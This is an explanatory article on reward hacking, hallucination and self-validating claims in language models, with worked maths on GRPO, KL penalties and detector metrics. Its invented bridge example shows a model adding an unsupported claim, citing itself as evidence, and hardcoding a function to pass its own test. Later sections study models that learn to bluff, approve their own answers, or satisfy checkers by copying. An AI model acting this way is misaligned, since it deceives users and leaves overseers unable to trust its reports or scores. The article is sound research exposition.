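# Training language models to detect ungrounded claims, self-validating claims and reward gaming

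## What ungrounded claims, self-validating claims and reward gaming are

A large language model writes text one piece (a token) at a time, choosing each from probabilities it learned from a large amount of writing. This readily produces fluent text, but less reliably accurate text, so developers train the model further by scoring its answers and adjusting it to favour the kind that score well. Researchers have tried to use this further training to teach models to recognise three faults: ungrounded claims, which the evidence does not support; self-validating claims, which rest only on the model's own output; and reward gaming, which is earning a high score without doing the task. This is difficult partly because training on a badly chosen score can produce all three.

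The following invented exchange contains an ungrounded claim, a self-validating claim and reward gaming, in that order. A user gives a model three passages about a bridge and asks how long it stayed closed. The first gives the closing date, 3 March 2021, the second gives the reopening date, 14 June 2021, and the third describes the cost of the repairs. The model correctly answers 103 days, but adds that the firm that repaired the bridge also built the town library, which no passage mentions. When the user asks where this came from, the model replies that, as stated above, the firm built the library. The user then asks for a function that counts the days between any two dates, with a test. The model writes a function that always returns 103 and a test that checks only 3 March to 14 June, so the test passes.

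The library sentence is an ungrounded claim because the evidence available to the model does not support it, whether or not it is true. The reply that defends it is a self-validating claim, since its only support comes from the model that made it. The function is reward gaming if the training reward is "the tests pass", because it raises the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Most papers call this "reward hacking", and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists several near-synonyms, including specification gaming and reward overoptimization.

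### Ungrounded and false are different things

An ungrounded claim may still be true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction for news summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They counted any span that the article did not support as a hallucination, the usual word in the field. They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. In one extrinsic hallucination, a system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article did not give the year. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations that the annotators found were wrong, but that figure describes systems from 2020 and shouldn't be applied to current models.

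A claim is faithful if it agrees with the sources supplied to the model, and factual if it agrees with the world. It can be either one without the other. If June had been misprinted as July in the passage about the reopening and the model repeated the error, its claim would be faithful but not factual.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, formalize the two standards for questions that come with short reference answers. Each answer is split into single claims. The faithfulness label marks the answer as a hallucination if the reference does not support every claim. The factuality label marks it only if the reference contradicts a claim, or if a specific, checkable claim (a date, a name, a number) is untrue. The labels agree on a correct answer with nothing added, on a wrong answer, and on a correct answer with a false detail.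 They disagree on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks, such as the library sentence if the firm did build the library.

Confusing faithfulness with factual correctness has practical effects. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factuality and compared those labels with automatic ones. When the prompt described faithfulness, language models used as judges tended to mark correct answers wrong because they said more than the reference did. Rewording the prompt to ask about factual correctness improved agreement with the human labels for most pairs of judge and answering model.

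Dataset builders have to decide whether to count a claim as hallucination when it is missing from the sources but may be true. *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of model answers with the faulty spans marked, does count such claims, and gives them an extra tag, "implicit_true", for users who want the looser standard. In its question-answering part, which closely resembles the bridge example, each question comes with up to three passages, according to *LettuceDetect* (2025).

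Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that a definition must specify a reference world, the part of it that the model can see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. Their example is a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. A model that replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address contradicts the passage but is right about the real world. They classify claims as true, false or unknown, and count an answer as a hallucination only if it contains a false claim. If the three passages are the reference world, the library sentence is unknown, so they would not count it as a hallucination, although *RAGTruth* would mark it. Of the two definitions, only *RAGTruth*'s would lead a reward based on it to penalize the sentence.

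### Four ways for a model to be its own evidence

"Self-validating claim" is a working term, not a standard one. It covers four practices that look quite unlike each other:

- The model's own text: it cites something that it wrote earlier, as with the library.
- The model's own vote: it answers the same question many times, and the commonest answer counts as correct.
- The model's own test: it writes the check that its work then passes, as with the function that returns 103.
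- The model's own grade: it scores its own answers, and the score counts as evidence of their quality.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that take their training signal from the model itself. One rewards answers for matching the majority of the model's own samples, without using a reference answer. The other uses the model's judgments of its own answers to decide which ones training should prefer.

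A self-validating claim can still be true, and its support may have some value. Liu, Xu and colleagues report that majority-vote labels help training even though they are not always accurate. But the claim and its support have the same cause, so an error can affect both. If a model misreads a date the same way in nine out of ten attempts, the majority vote will give the wrong date.

### How a reward changes a model

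Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, a reward function gives each one a number, and an update makes some answers more probable and others less.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), decides which answers go up by comparing them with each other. An older method, PPO, needs a second large model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average of the group in its place. The advantage of an answer with reward r is

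A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where both statistics come from the rewards of the answers to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes four answers of ten sentences each, and the reward is the share of sentences that the passages support. The mean is 0.7. The standard deviation is 0.224, if one divides by the size of the group as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does.

| Answer | Supported sentences | Reward | Advantage |
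|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | +1.34 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | +0.45 |
| C | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | −0.45 |
| D | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | −1.34 |

Training makes A and B more probable and C and D less probable, with a cap on how much a single update can gain by changing any one token's probability. In the standard form, every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage, so the two unsupported sentences in B become more probable along with the other eight, and the four supported sentences in D become less probable. The advantage depends only on how an answer scores relative to the other answers in its group. If the four answers had contained four, three, two and one supported sentences, their advantages would have been the same, and GRPO would have reinforced an answer with six unsupported sentences as strongly as it reinforces A. If all four answers tie, their advantages are zero and the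 reward doesn't affect the update.

Training often includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's answer distribution away from that of the starting model. The policy then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the starting model, KL measures how far the two distributions have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04 and 64 answers per question. Many implementations set β to zero and drop the term, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). Where the term stays in, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the policy that maximises the objective:

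π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r / β) / Z,

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's final probability is therefore its starting probability times a factor that grows exponentially with reward. The penalty makes rare answers expensive. It forbids none that the starting model could have written.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, without the reinforcement learning loop. Its loss makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The loss uses the starting model as a reference, which builds in the KL constraint. A detector can supply the pairs by ranking answers.

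### Why any measurable reward is a proxy

No program can compute whether an answer is useful and fully supported, so developers compute a proxy reward and hope that it rises with usefulness and support. Wang and colleagues find a gap in each of the usual sources of this reward. Human ratings reduce many values to one number, which an authoritative tone can raise. An AI judge passes on its blind spots to the model being trained. Unit tests and answer keys are objective but narrow, because they check only the result, not how the model reached it.

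The share of supported sentences also has such a gap. As a complete answer, "The bridge was closed" scores 1.0, but it is a vacuous claim, which means it counts as supported because it adds almost nothing to the question. An answer with both dates in one sentence, the 103 days in another and the library in a third scores 0.67 because the library sentence is unsupported, but most users would prefer it to the first answer.

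*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In its example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no improvement in the proxy can lower the true total. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together have twice the true reward. So a proxy can sometimes leave out part of the true reward without harm, but it is hard to tell when by looking.

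Skalse and colleagues then proved that, when all policies are considered, including those that act at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This establishes that there are two policies where the one with more proxy reward has less true reward. It leaves open whether training will ever move from the better policy to the worse, a limit they acknowledge. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition that is easier to measure in experiments. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy results in less true reward than the base policy had. For a language model, the natural base policy is the model before training.

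Reward hacking occurs in practice as well as in theory. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In the pattern they describe, the proxy and true rewards both rise for a while, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising, so anyone tracking only the proxy would think the run had succeeded.

### What changes when a detector becomes the reward

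A detector is any model or program that flags one of the three faults, and it makes errors. These errors affect only the grades when the detector is used just for grading, but when it supplies the reward, a faulty answer that it misses gets a positive advantage and becomes more common. Training then moves the policy toward answers that the detector misjudges.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts one trick of phrasing, that 1% of the starting model's answers contain the trick and score 1.0, and that every other answer scores 0.6. Used as a grader, the detector wrongly accepts one answer in a hundred. Used as a reward with a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of the trick by e⁴, about 55, and the trick appears in roughly 36% of answers. With β = 0.04, the share passes 99%. Real runs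 stop short of the optimum, and GRPO rescales its rewards, so this example shows only the direction of the effect, not what would happen to a particular model.

Reward models that score mathematics solutions provide some evidence that a model can grade well without working well as a training reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues collect results in which models that score every step of a solution pick correct answers better than models that score only the whole. In one comparison, with up to 1,860 candidate solutions per problem, the step-scorer's choices were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the whole-solution scorer. The step-scorers have no such clear lead when used as training rewards, and policies have learned to exploit some of them by adding correct but needless steps to solutions. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on labelled examples may not match performance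 in reinforcement learning.

A detector has three uses, and the pressure on it differs in each:

- As a filter, it picks the best of several answers before a user sees them, or removes bad examples from training data. Picking the highest score out of many already favours answers that fool the detector, but the filter can only choose among answers that the model produces anyway. Filtered training data carries the detector's mistakes into the next model.
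- As an evaluator, it measures a finished model. The answers feel no pressure from it, at least until developers start choosing between models by its score.
- As a training reward, it faces a policy that shifts, update after update, toward whatever it accepts.

Careful researchers train a model with one detector and measure it with another, a held-out judge that played no part in the reward. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study models that learned to satisfy a support checker by copying their passages. Its main judge came from a different model family than the checker. A held-out judge can still make the same mistakes as the checker, since both may have learned from similar text, so researchers usually also have people label a sample.

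Evidence on whether any of this training works comes in several kinds, which deserve different amounts of trust:

- Theory can prove that a reward has a bad optimum under stated assumptions. It cannot tell how soon a real training run gets there, or whether it does.
- Tests of detectors on labelled data measure how often a detector is right about answers that somebody has already collected. They cannot measure how it holds up once a policy trains against it.
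- Controlled training experiments change one signal and compare the resulting models, so they can show cause and effect. Most use small models and short runs, and their results may not carry over to large ones.
- An independent reproduction shows whether a result survives a change of hands. A single failure to reproduce cannot settle whether the method or the second attempt was at fault.
- Tests of released models capture what users actually meet. Without the training recipe, a tester cannot say which signal produced the behaviour.

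## What theory says about self-generated rewards and rewards for guessing

Working out which policy would score best under a reward can reveal some of the reward's faults before any training run. Two short calculations of this kind matter here. The first considers a model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority vote, and the second gives the confidence above which a guess scores better than "I don't know".

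### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Suppose a model answers the bridge question many times. In 40% of its attempts, it counts both the closing day and the reopening day and answers 104 days. In 35%, it gives the correct answer, 103, and the other 25% give a range of different numbers. An attempt earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise, so only the attempts that answer 104 earn the reward.

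The formula already given for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β comes from rearranging the training objective into

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*),

where π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z. The term β log Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore π*.

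Since r is either 1 or 0, the optimum multiplies the probability of every attempt that ends in 104 by e^(1/β), leaves the rest alone, and rescales so that everything adds up to one. A majority share of p becomes

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

For β = 0.5 the factor is e², about 7.4, and a share of 0.4 becomes 2.96 / (2.96 + 0.6), or 0.83. Repeating the step with the new model as the starting model raises the share to 0.97.

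| Answer | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 (wrong) | 40% | 83% | 97% |
| 103 (right) | 35% | 10% | 2% |
| Other | 25% | 7% | 1% |

The calculation never uses the correct answer. If 103 had been the most common answer, the same two steps would have raised it from 40% to 97%, and the reward would have appeared to work very well.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect sharpening and proves a general version for majority voting. The theorem covers a single prompt and assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that every update raises its share. The share then converges to 1, and the policy converges to the starting model restricted to the majority answer, so different ways of reaching 104 keep their relative probabilities.

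The stated rate of convergence is e^(−1/β). With β = 0.5, the probability left on other answers eventually shrinks to about 14% of its previous value each round. That rate is exact only if each update reaches its optimum, whereas ordinary training takes one gradient step and moves only part of the way. The proof therefore requires every step to cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance. It is not enough for the favored answer's probability to keep rising, because it could level off below 1. The theorem also assumes that each step's penalty is measured from the current model. If the penalty is instead always measured from the original model, the optimum stays at 0.83 however long training lasts, which limits the sharpening but does not reverse it.

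He and colleagues checked the assumptions on four mathematics problems, drawing 1,024 answers per step for 50 steps. The majority answer never changed, and its share started between 7% and 15% and rose to at least 98.5%. Their ordinary runs draw only eight answers, which makes the vote much noisier. In the bridge example, the answer 103 would outnumber the answer 104 by chance in about a third of groups of eight.

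The theorem predicts that accuracy across many prompts will end up matching that of the starting model's majority vote. The majority vote is often more accurate than a single attempt, which explains why training on votes can help at first. The theorem doesn't explain why accuracy would later fall below its starting level, because that requires updates on one prompt to damage the answers to others, and the theorem treats each prompt in isolation. Such damage occurred when He and colleagues made 1,024 updates on one fixed set of votes. The majority reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks dropped to zero.

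Other intrinsic rewards (those computed only from the model's own outputs or probabilities) use confidence instead of votes. He and colleagues argue that these sharpen too. If the reward rises with the model's probability for an answer, the most probable answer gets the largest reward. The update then increases that answer's lead over the others, which raises its reward further. They call this argument a proof sketch, and it doesn't cover self-certainty, a reward for moving the model's next-token probabilities away from uniform. Their broader claim that all intrinsic methods sharpen therefore rests partly on experiments.

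One remedy is to add a pull that keeps the policy's probability spread over several answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how strong the pull must be in an idealised model of a single prompt, where an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it. With ten possible answers, a pull weaker than 0.1 leaves the initially most common answer with over 90% of the probability. A pull stronger than about 0.28 spreads the policy evenly over all ten, including the wrong ones. Between those values, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. If the most common answer starts at 40% and the other nine share the rest equally, it takes a pull of about 0.27 to stop that answer from dominating. But a pull that treats all answers alike never changes their order. It can keep 103 among the samples, where some other method might select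 it, but it cannot make 103 more likely than 104.

### One set of weights as author and verifier

A model can also grade its own answers directly. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, examine a set-up in which one set of weights writes an answer and then judges, requirement by requirement, whether the answer meets a checklist. The average reward then depends on the weights θ in two places:

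J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) × v_θ(y),

where the sum runs over answers y and v_θ(y) is the model's verdict on y. J can grow because the model writes better answers, or because it approves more of the answers it was writing anyway. With a separate verifier whose weights stay fixed, J can grow only if the model writes answers that this verifier scores more highly.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and it approves 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Its reward, the share of answers it approves, is 0.6. The reward rises to 0.72 if the model gets 70% of its answers right, or if its answers stay the same but it approves 95% of the right ones and 49% of the wrong ones. A model that wrote only right answers would score 0.9 at the original approval rates, while a model that approves everything scores 1.0.

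Dash and colleagues call the end state always-yes collapse. It is hard to escape because answers that all get the maximum reward have zero advantage. They also point out that a verifier with the same weights as the model that writes the answers shares that model's biases, so it may be most overconfident about the answers the model finds easiest to produce. Good results on a test set of other answers would not rule this out.

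How strongly training favours approval depends on the implementation. If the update optimises the verdicts along with the answers, it rewards leniency directly. If it treats the verdicts as fixed numbers, it doesn't reward leniency directly, but the verdicts still come from weights that change at every step, and nothing corrects them when they drift. Dash and colleagues, whose run without these safeguards lost accuracy, add a penalty for approving failed answers and further training on verdicts with known labels. The labels are evidence that the model did not produce, so its grades no longer depend on its judgment alone.

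### A positive guarantee and its conditions

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They study a model whose reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. The model trains for T rounds, each starting from the previous round's model and using n pairs of its own answers. In the notation above, an ideal round raises the probability of every answer to the power 1 + 1/β, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.

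Their main theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

1 / (γ δ √n) × [1/√m + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nm))^((T−1)/2)].

Here κ₀ is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its favourite answer, so a hesitant model has a large κ₀. The theorem needs these conditions:

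- The class of models under training contains the exact optimum of the training objective.
- The penalty weight β is at most about 1/√n, so the penalty weakens as the data grow.
- The favourite answer has a probability of at least m > 0 on every prompt and in every round.
- The log-probability gap between the favourite and the runner-up never falls below γ > 0.

Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round can fail badly on hard cases when κ₀ is large compared with n. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so they conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor initialisation.

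Neither the theorem's conditions nor its bound depends on whether the answers are correct. If each number in the bridge example has a single wording, each ideal round with β = 0.5 cubes the ratio of 104's probability to 103's. The wrong answer's lead therefore grows every round, and this counts as success under the theorem. He and colleagues describe the same sharpening and call the result collapse when the majority is wrong, whereas Fu and colleagues call it internal consistency and say that the early rounds are not aimed at an external preference.

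The guarantee is also limited because extra rounds, however many, can at most halve the bound. The minimum m covers the starting model too, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/m, and the term that shrinks with repetition is never larger than the term that stays. The bound is weaker still for long answers. An answer of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, has a joint probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹², and with m that small the bound is uninformative unless each round uses roughly a hundred billion samples. The theorem does support the more modest claim that self-rewarding can help a model whose most likely answers are already mostly right, but which gives them too rarely.

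### When a guess pays

A model that rewards its own confidence has no reason to admit ignorance. External grading can have the same defect, even when the grader knows every answer. Let a correct answer earn a, a wrong one lose b, and "I don't know" earn c. A model that is right with probability p expects pa − (1 − p)b from answering, and this exceeds c when

p > (b + c) / (a + b).

| Scoring rule | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answer if p exceeds |
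|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some credit for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Penalty of 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 3 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Penalty of 9 | 1 | −9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucination persists because most tests grade answers as simply right or wrong, so any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scale may still rank "I don't know" below an answer that contains a hallucination.

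Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. A model that admits when it doesn't know scores 60, while one that always guesses will, on average, score 70 and make 30 false statements. Developers who choose by accuracy will pick the guesser, and training on the same scores also encourages guessing. Letting the models search for sources doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

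Scoring explains why guesses survive later training, but Kalai and colleagues trace their origin to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Any such model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, by counting a statement as valid when its probability is above a cut-off. They prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus some terms that are usually small. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so no classifier can do well on the ones it has not seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text. Hallucination is not inevitable, because a program that answers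 from a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no such errors.

The proposed remedy is to state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. With these scores, the formula gives a threshold of exactly t. (For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the paper prints 2.) In the example above, setting t = 0.5 deducts one point for each mistake, so the guesser's score drops to 40 while the other model's stays at 60.

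Kalai and colleagues want this change in the mainstream benchmarks, since a few special hallucination tests have little effect when many other tests reward guessing. They also want the instructions to state t, because the right amount of caution depends on t and the model doesn't know it if the penalty is hidden. When the prompt states t, a single model can do best at every value of t by comparing its confidence with it.

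The argument shows the direction of the incentive but doesn't measure how much hallucination comes from scoring. The proposed rule works only if the model has a usable estimate of p. It also depends on the grader's accuracy. If the grader accepts one wrong answer in five, a model facing t = 0.75 gains from answering whenever its confidence is above 0.69. Four of the ten benchmarks use language models as graders, and Kalai and colleagues say these may sometimes mark incorrect bluffs as correct.

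The rule penalizes false claims, not ungrounded ones. Under it, a model that is 95% sure the repair firm built the library should say so even at t = 0.9, even though no passage says so. To discourage this, a developer has to count unsupported claims as wrong.

### When training teaches a model to bluff

These thresholds describe the best policy, but training may not find it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) try to predict where training will end. In one of their tasks, a model must say whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm, or it can answer "correct", which tests can never fully confirm. Rewarding unconfirmed "correct" answers therefore also rewards the model for calling a buggy function correct whenever that function passes its tests.

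Let the bluff pay u for certain and a confirmed counterexample pay r. If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average. This is the abstention calculation again, except that the bluff is now the safe option. Whenever a GRPO group contains both bluffs and attempts, training tends to reinforce whichever pays more. The simplest prediction is that honesty survives training if

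pr / u > 1.

The full condition is p̃r / u > 1 + κ, and both p̃ and κ change during training. p̃ is the success rate, weighted toward the functions on which the model still gives both verdicts, and it rises as the model's counterexamples improve. κ comes from the functions that are correct. Training the model to call these functions "correct" also pushes it to call buggy ones "correct", because the same weights handle every function. This effect fades once the model gives steady verdicts on the correct functions. A run in which p̃r / u starts just above 1 should therefore drift toward bluffing at first and then recover.

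Bottman and Oblomkov tested the simple prediction in seven conditions, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Four conditions used logic puzzles, in which the model says whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Two used Python functions, and one used school mathematics with "I don't know" as an allowed answer. They measured p before training and fitted no constants. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict on at most 20% of the questions where a bluff was possible. The exact threshold is less certain. For both code models it lies between 0.95 and 2.0, with a single run at each end. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and they calculate that restoring it would lower the threshold to r = u for one model.

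Just below a ratio of 1, bluffs earn more reward than attempts and crowd them out, but a checker that rewards only valid attempts also makes the attempts better. Honesty recovers if the success rate passes the break-even point before the attempts die out, which is the race in the paper's title. To isolate the effect of checking, Bottman and Oblomkov trained matching models under a lottery, which rewarded attempts at random. The average reward was the same at the start, but the lottery did not train the models to make better attempts. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs stayed honest or became honest again, two ended in between and two collapsed.

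Three of the nine pairs used harder puzzles, at a ratio of 0.92. Before these runs finished, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a model of the race to runs at other ratios and recorded its forecast. The model predicted that each checked run had only a 4% to 13% chance of winning the race within 160 steps, but that the checked runs would stay more honest than the lottery runs, which would all collapse. The forecast was correct, and the checked runs finished with honest verdicts on 20% to 47% of the puzzles where a bluff was possible, compared with at most 0.2% for the lottery runs.

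## Labelled datasets and how well trained detectors do on them

The scoring rules in the previous section work only if a grader can tell supported claims from unsupported ones, and honest work from gaming. Building such a grader starts with examples that people or other models have labelled.

Claims are usually given one of three labels taken from fact-checking, depending on whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or doesn't contain enough information to decide. In the bridge example, the passages support "the bridge reopened in June", refute "the bridge reopened in July", and don't contain enough information to decide whether the repair firm built the library. A claim with either of the last two labels is ungrounded, and many later datasets merge the two into "unsupported".

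### From Wikipedia claims to model answers

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) applied this scheme to 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote the claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. According to *CFEVER* (2024), these sentences came from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages. Annotators who did not know the original sentence then labelled each claim. If they chose "supported" or "refuted", they also recorded the sentences that settled it. Their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Thorne and colleagues' first system labelled 50.91% of claims correctly but also found the right evidence for only 31.87%, so more than a third of its correct labels lacked correct evidence.

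Later work found that FEVER claims containing a negation were so often false that a system reading only the claim did as well as one that also read the evidence, as *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022) reports. Such a system has learned how annotators write false claims, which doesn't help it check true ones. Most FEVER claims are also simple to check, since only 16.82% need more than one sentence of evidence, according to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020).

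VitaminC, a dataset from 2021, makes the claim-only shortcut much less useful. According to *TRUE* (2022), VitaminC's builders collected Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual revision. For each pair, annotators wrote one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and another that the new sentence supports and the old one refutes. A system that ignores the evidence gives a claim the same label with either sentence, so it can't be right both times.

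People wrote the claims in both datasets, and models may make different mistakes. *RAGTruth* has human labels on 17,790 answers that models wrote, with six answers for each of 2,965 prompts. The prompts asked for an answer to a question, a news summary or a description of a business. Two annotators marked the faulty spans in every answer, and a third review followed if they differed considerably. The annotators sorted the spans into conflicts with the source and baseless additions, which roughly match "refuted" and "not enough information". They also rated each span as evident or subtle. Baseless additions were much more common than conflicts, especially in answers to questions.

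*RAGTruth* is still in use. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public benchmark its authors know of with sources and human labels fine enough to test a detector word by word, and *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) also uses it. But its answers come from models released in 2023, and the fault rate varies widely between models. In the question-answering part, 51.2% of answers from Llama-2-7B contain a fault, compared with 4.4% of those from GPT-4, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). A detector that does well on Llama 2's faults may do worse on the rarer faults of a current model.

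### How a checker reaches a verdict

*MiniCheck* (2024) trains small checkers that read a document and a claim and return a score. They process an answer in four steps:

1. Split the answer into sentences and treat each sentence as a claim.
2. Pair the claim with each source document and compute a score for each pair.
3. Count a document as supporting the claim if the score is above a threshold, normally 0.5.
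4. Count the claim as supported if at least one document supports it.

One of the paper's examples is a model's summary of an interview about flight delays, which says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. This sentence contains four facts: the airlines' view of weather, their view of labour problems, and the experts' disagreement on each. In the interview, the expert says that airlines can control labour problems but accepts weather as an excuse. The interview therefore doesn't support the claim that experts disagree about weather, so the correct verdict on the whole sentence is "unsupported". The checker gives the sentence a single score without listing the four facts, and one unsupported fact has to be enough to make that score low. To detect that fact, the checker has to combine several remarks by the same speaker.

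The fourth step can fail when the evidence is spread over several documents. In the bridge example, the two dates are in separate passages and neither passage supports "103 days" alone, so a checker following these steps would probably reject the correct answer. Joining the passages into one document fixes this. *MiniCheck* mentions this option, but its test datasets did not require it.

Few existing datasets contained claims this complex, so *MiniCheck* uses synthetic training data. One procedure starts with a human-written claim. GPT-3.5 splits it into single facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For "the bridge was closed for 103 days", one sentence could give the closing date and the other the reopening date. GPT-4 then writes a document containing all the sentences, which supports the claim, and further documents that each omit one sentence.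 Each of these becomes a negative example if GPT-4 confirms that the fact no longer follows. The other procedure starts with a human-written document, has GPT-4 summarise parts of it, and removes sentences one at a time to see which facts lose their support.

Both procedures pair the same claim with documents that support it and documents that don't, much as VitaminC does. They produced about 14,000 examples, and the main checker was trained on these plus 21,000 from an older dataset.

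### Scoring a detector when faults are rare

Suppose a detector catches 90% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. The table shows its results on 1,000 answers at the fault rates given earlier for GPT-4 and Llama-2-7B.

| | 4.4% faulty | 51.2% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers caught | 40 of 44 | 461 of 512 |
| Good answers wrongly flagged | 96 of 956 | 49 of 488 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
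| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 29% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Recall is the share of faulty answers that the detector catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. The detector is equally good in both columns, but when faults are rare, seven in ten of its flags are false alarms. Plain accuracy is a poor guide here because a detector that never flags anything would score 95.6% in the left column. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty answers caught and the share of good answers passed, so the detector that never flags gets 50%. F1 combines precision and recall:

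F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

AUC (also written AUROC) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It needs no threshold and, like balanced accuracy, doesn't depend on how common faults are. This makes it useful for comparing detectors, but not for estimating how many false alarms a user will see.

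Span F1 applies the F1 formula to characters. If an annotator marks "also built the town library" (27 characters, with spaces) and a detector marks only "the town library" (16), precision is 1, recall is 16/27, and span F1 is 0.74. A detector that marks the entire 53-character sentence "The firm that repaired it also built the town library" gets 0.68. Both detectors found the fault, so span F1 partly measures agreement about where a fault begins.

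### What trained checkers achieve

*MiniCheck* was evaluated on ten human-labelled datasets, nearly all of them made up of model-written claims. The best version, with 770 million parameters, averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with this version and $107 with GPT-4. At that price, it is practical to check every answer during training, and later experiments used *MiniCheck* as a reward. Splitting each claim into single facts before checking costs two to four times as much, but it raised GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points and lowered the score of the best *MiniCheck* model.

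Scores varied widely between datasets. The small checker scored 86.2% on a dataset with model-written reasoning steps, but 59.0% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to expert-written questions. GPT-4 scored 59.2% on ExpertQA, and none of the other systems did much better. A detector that always gives the same verdict would score 50%.

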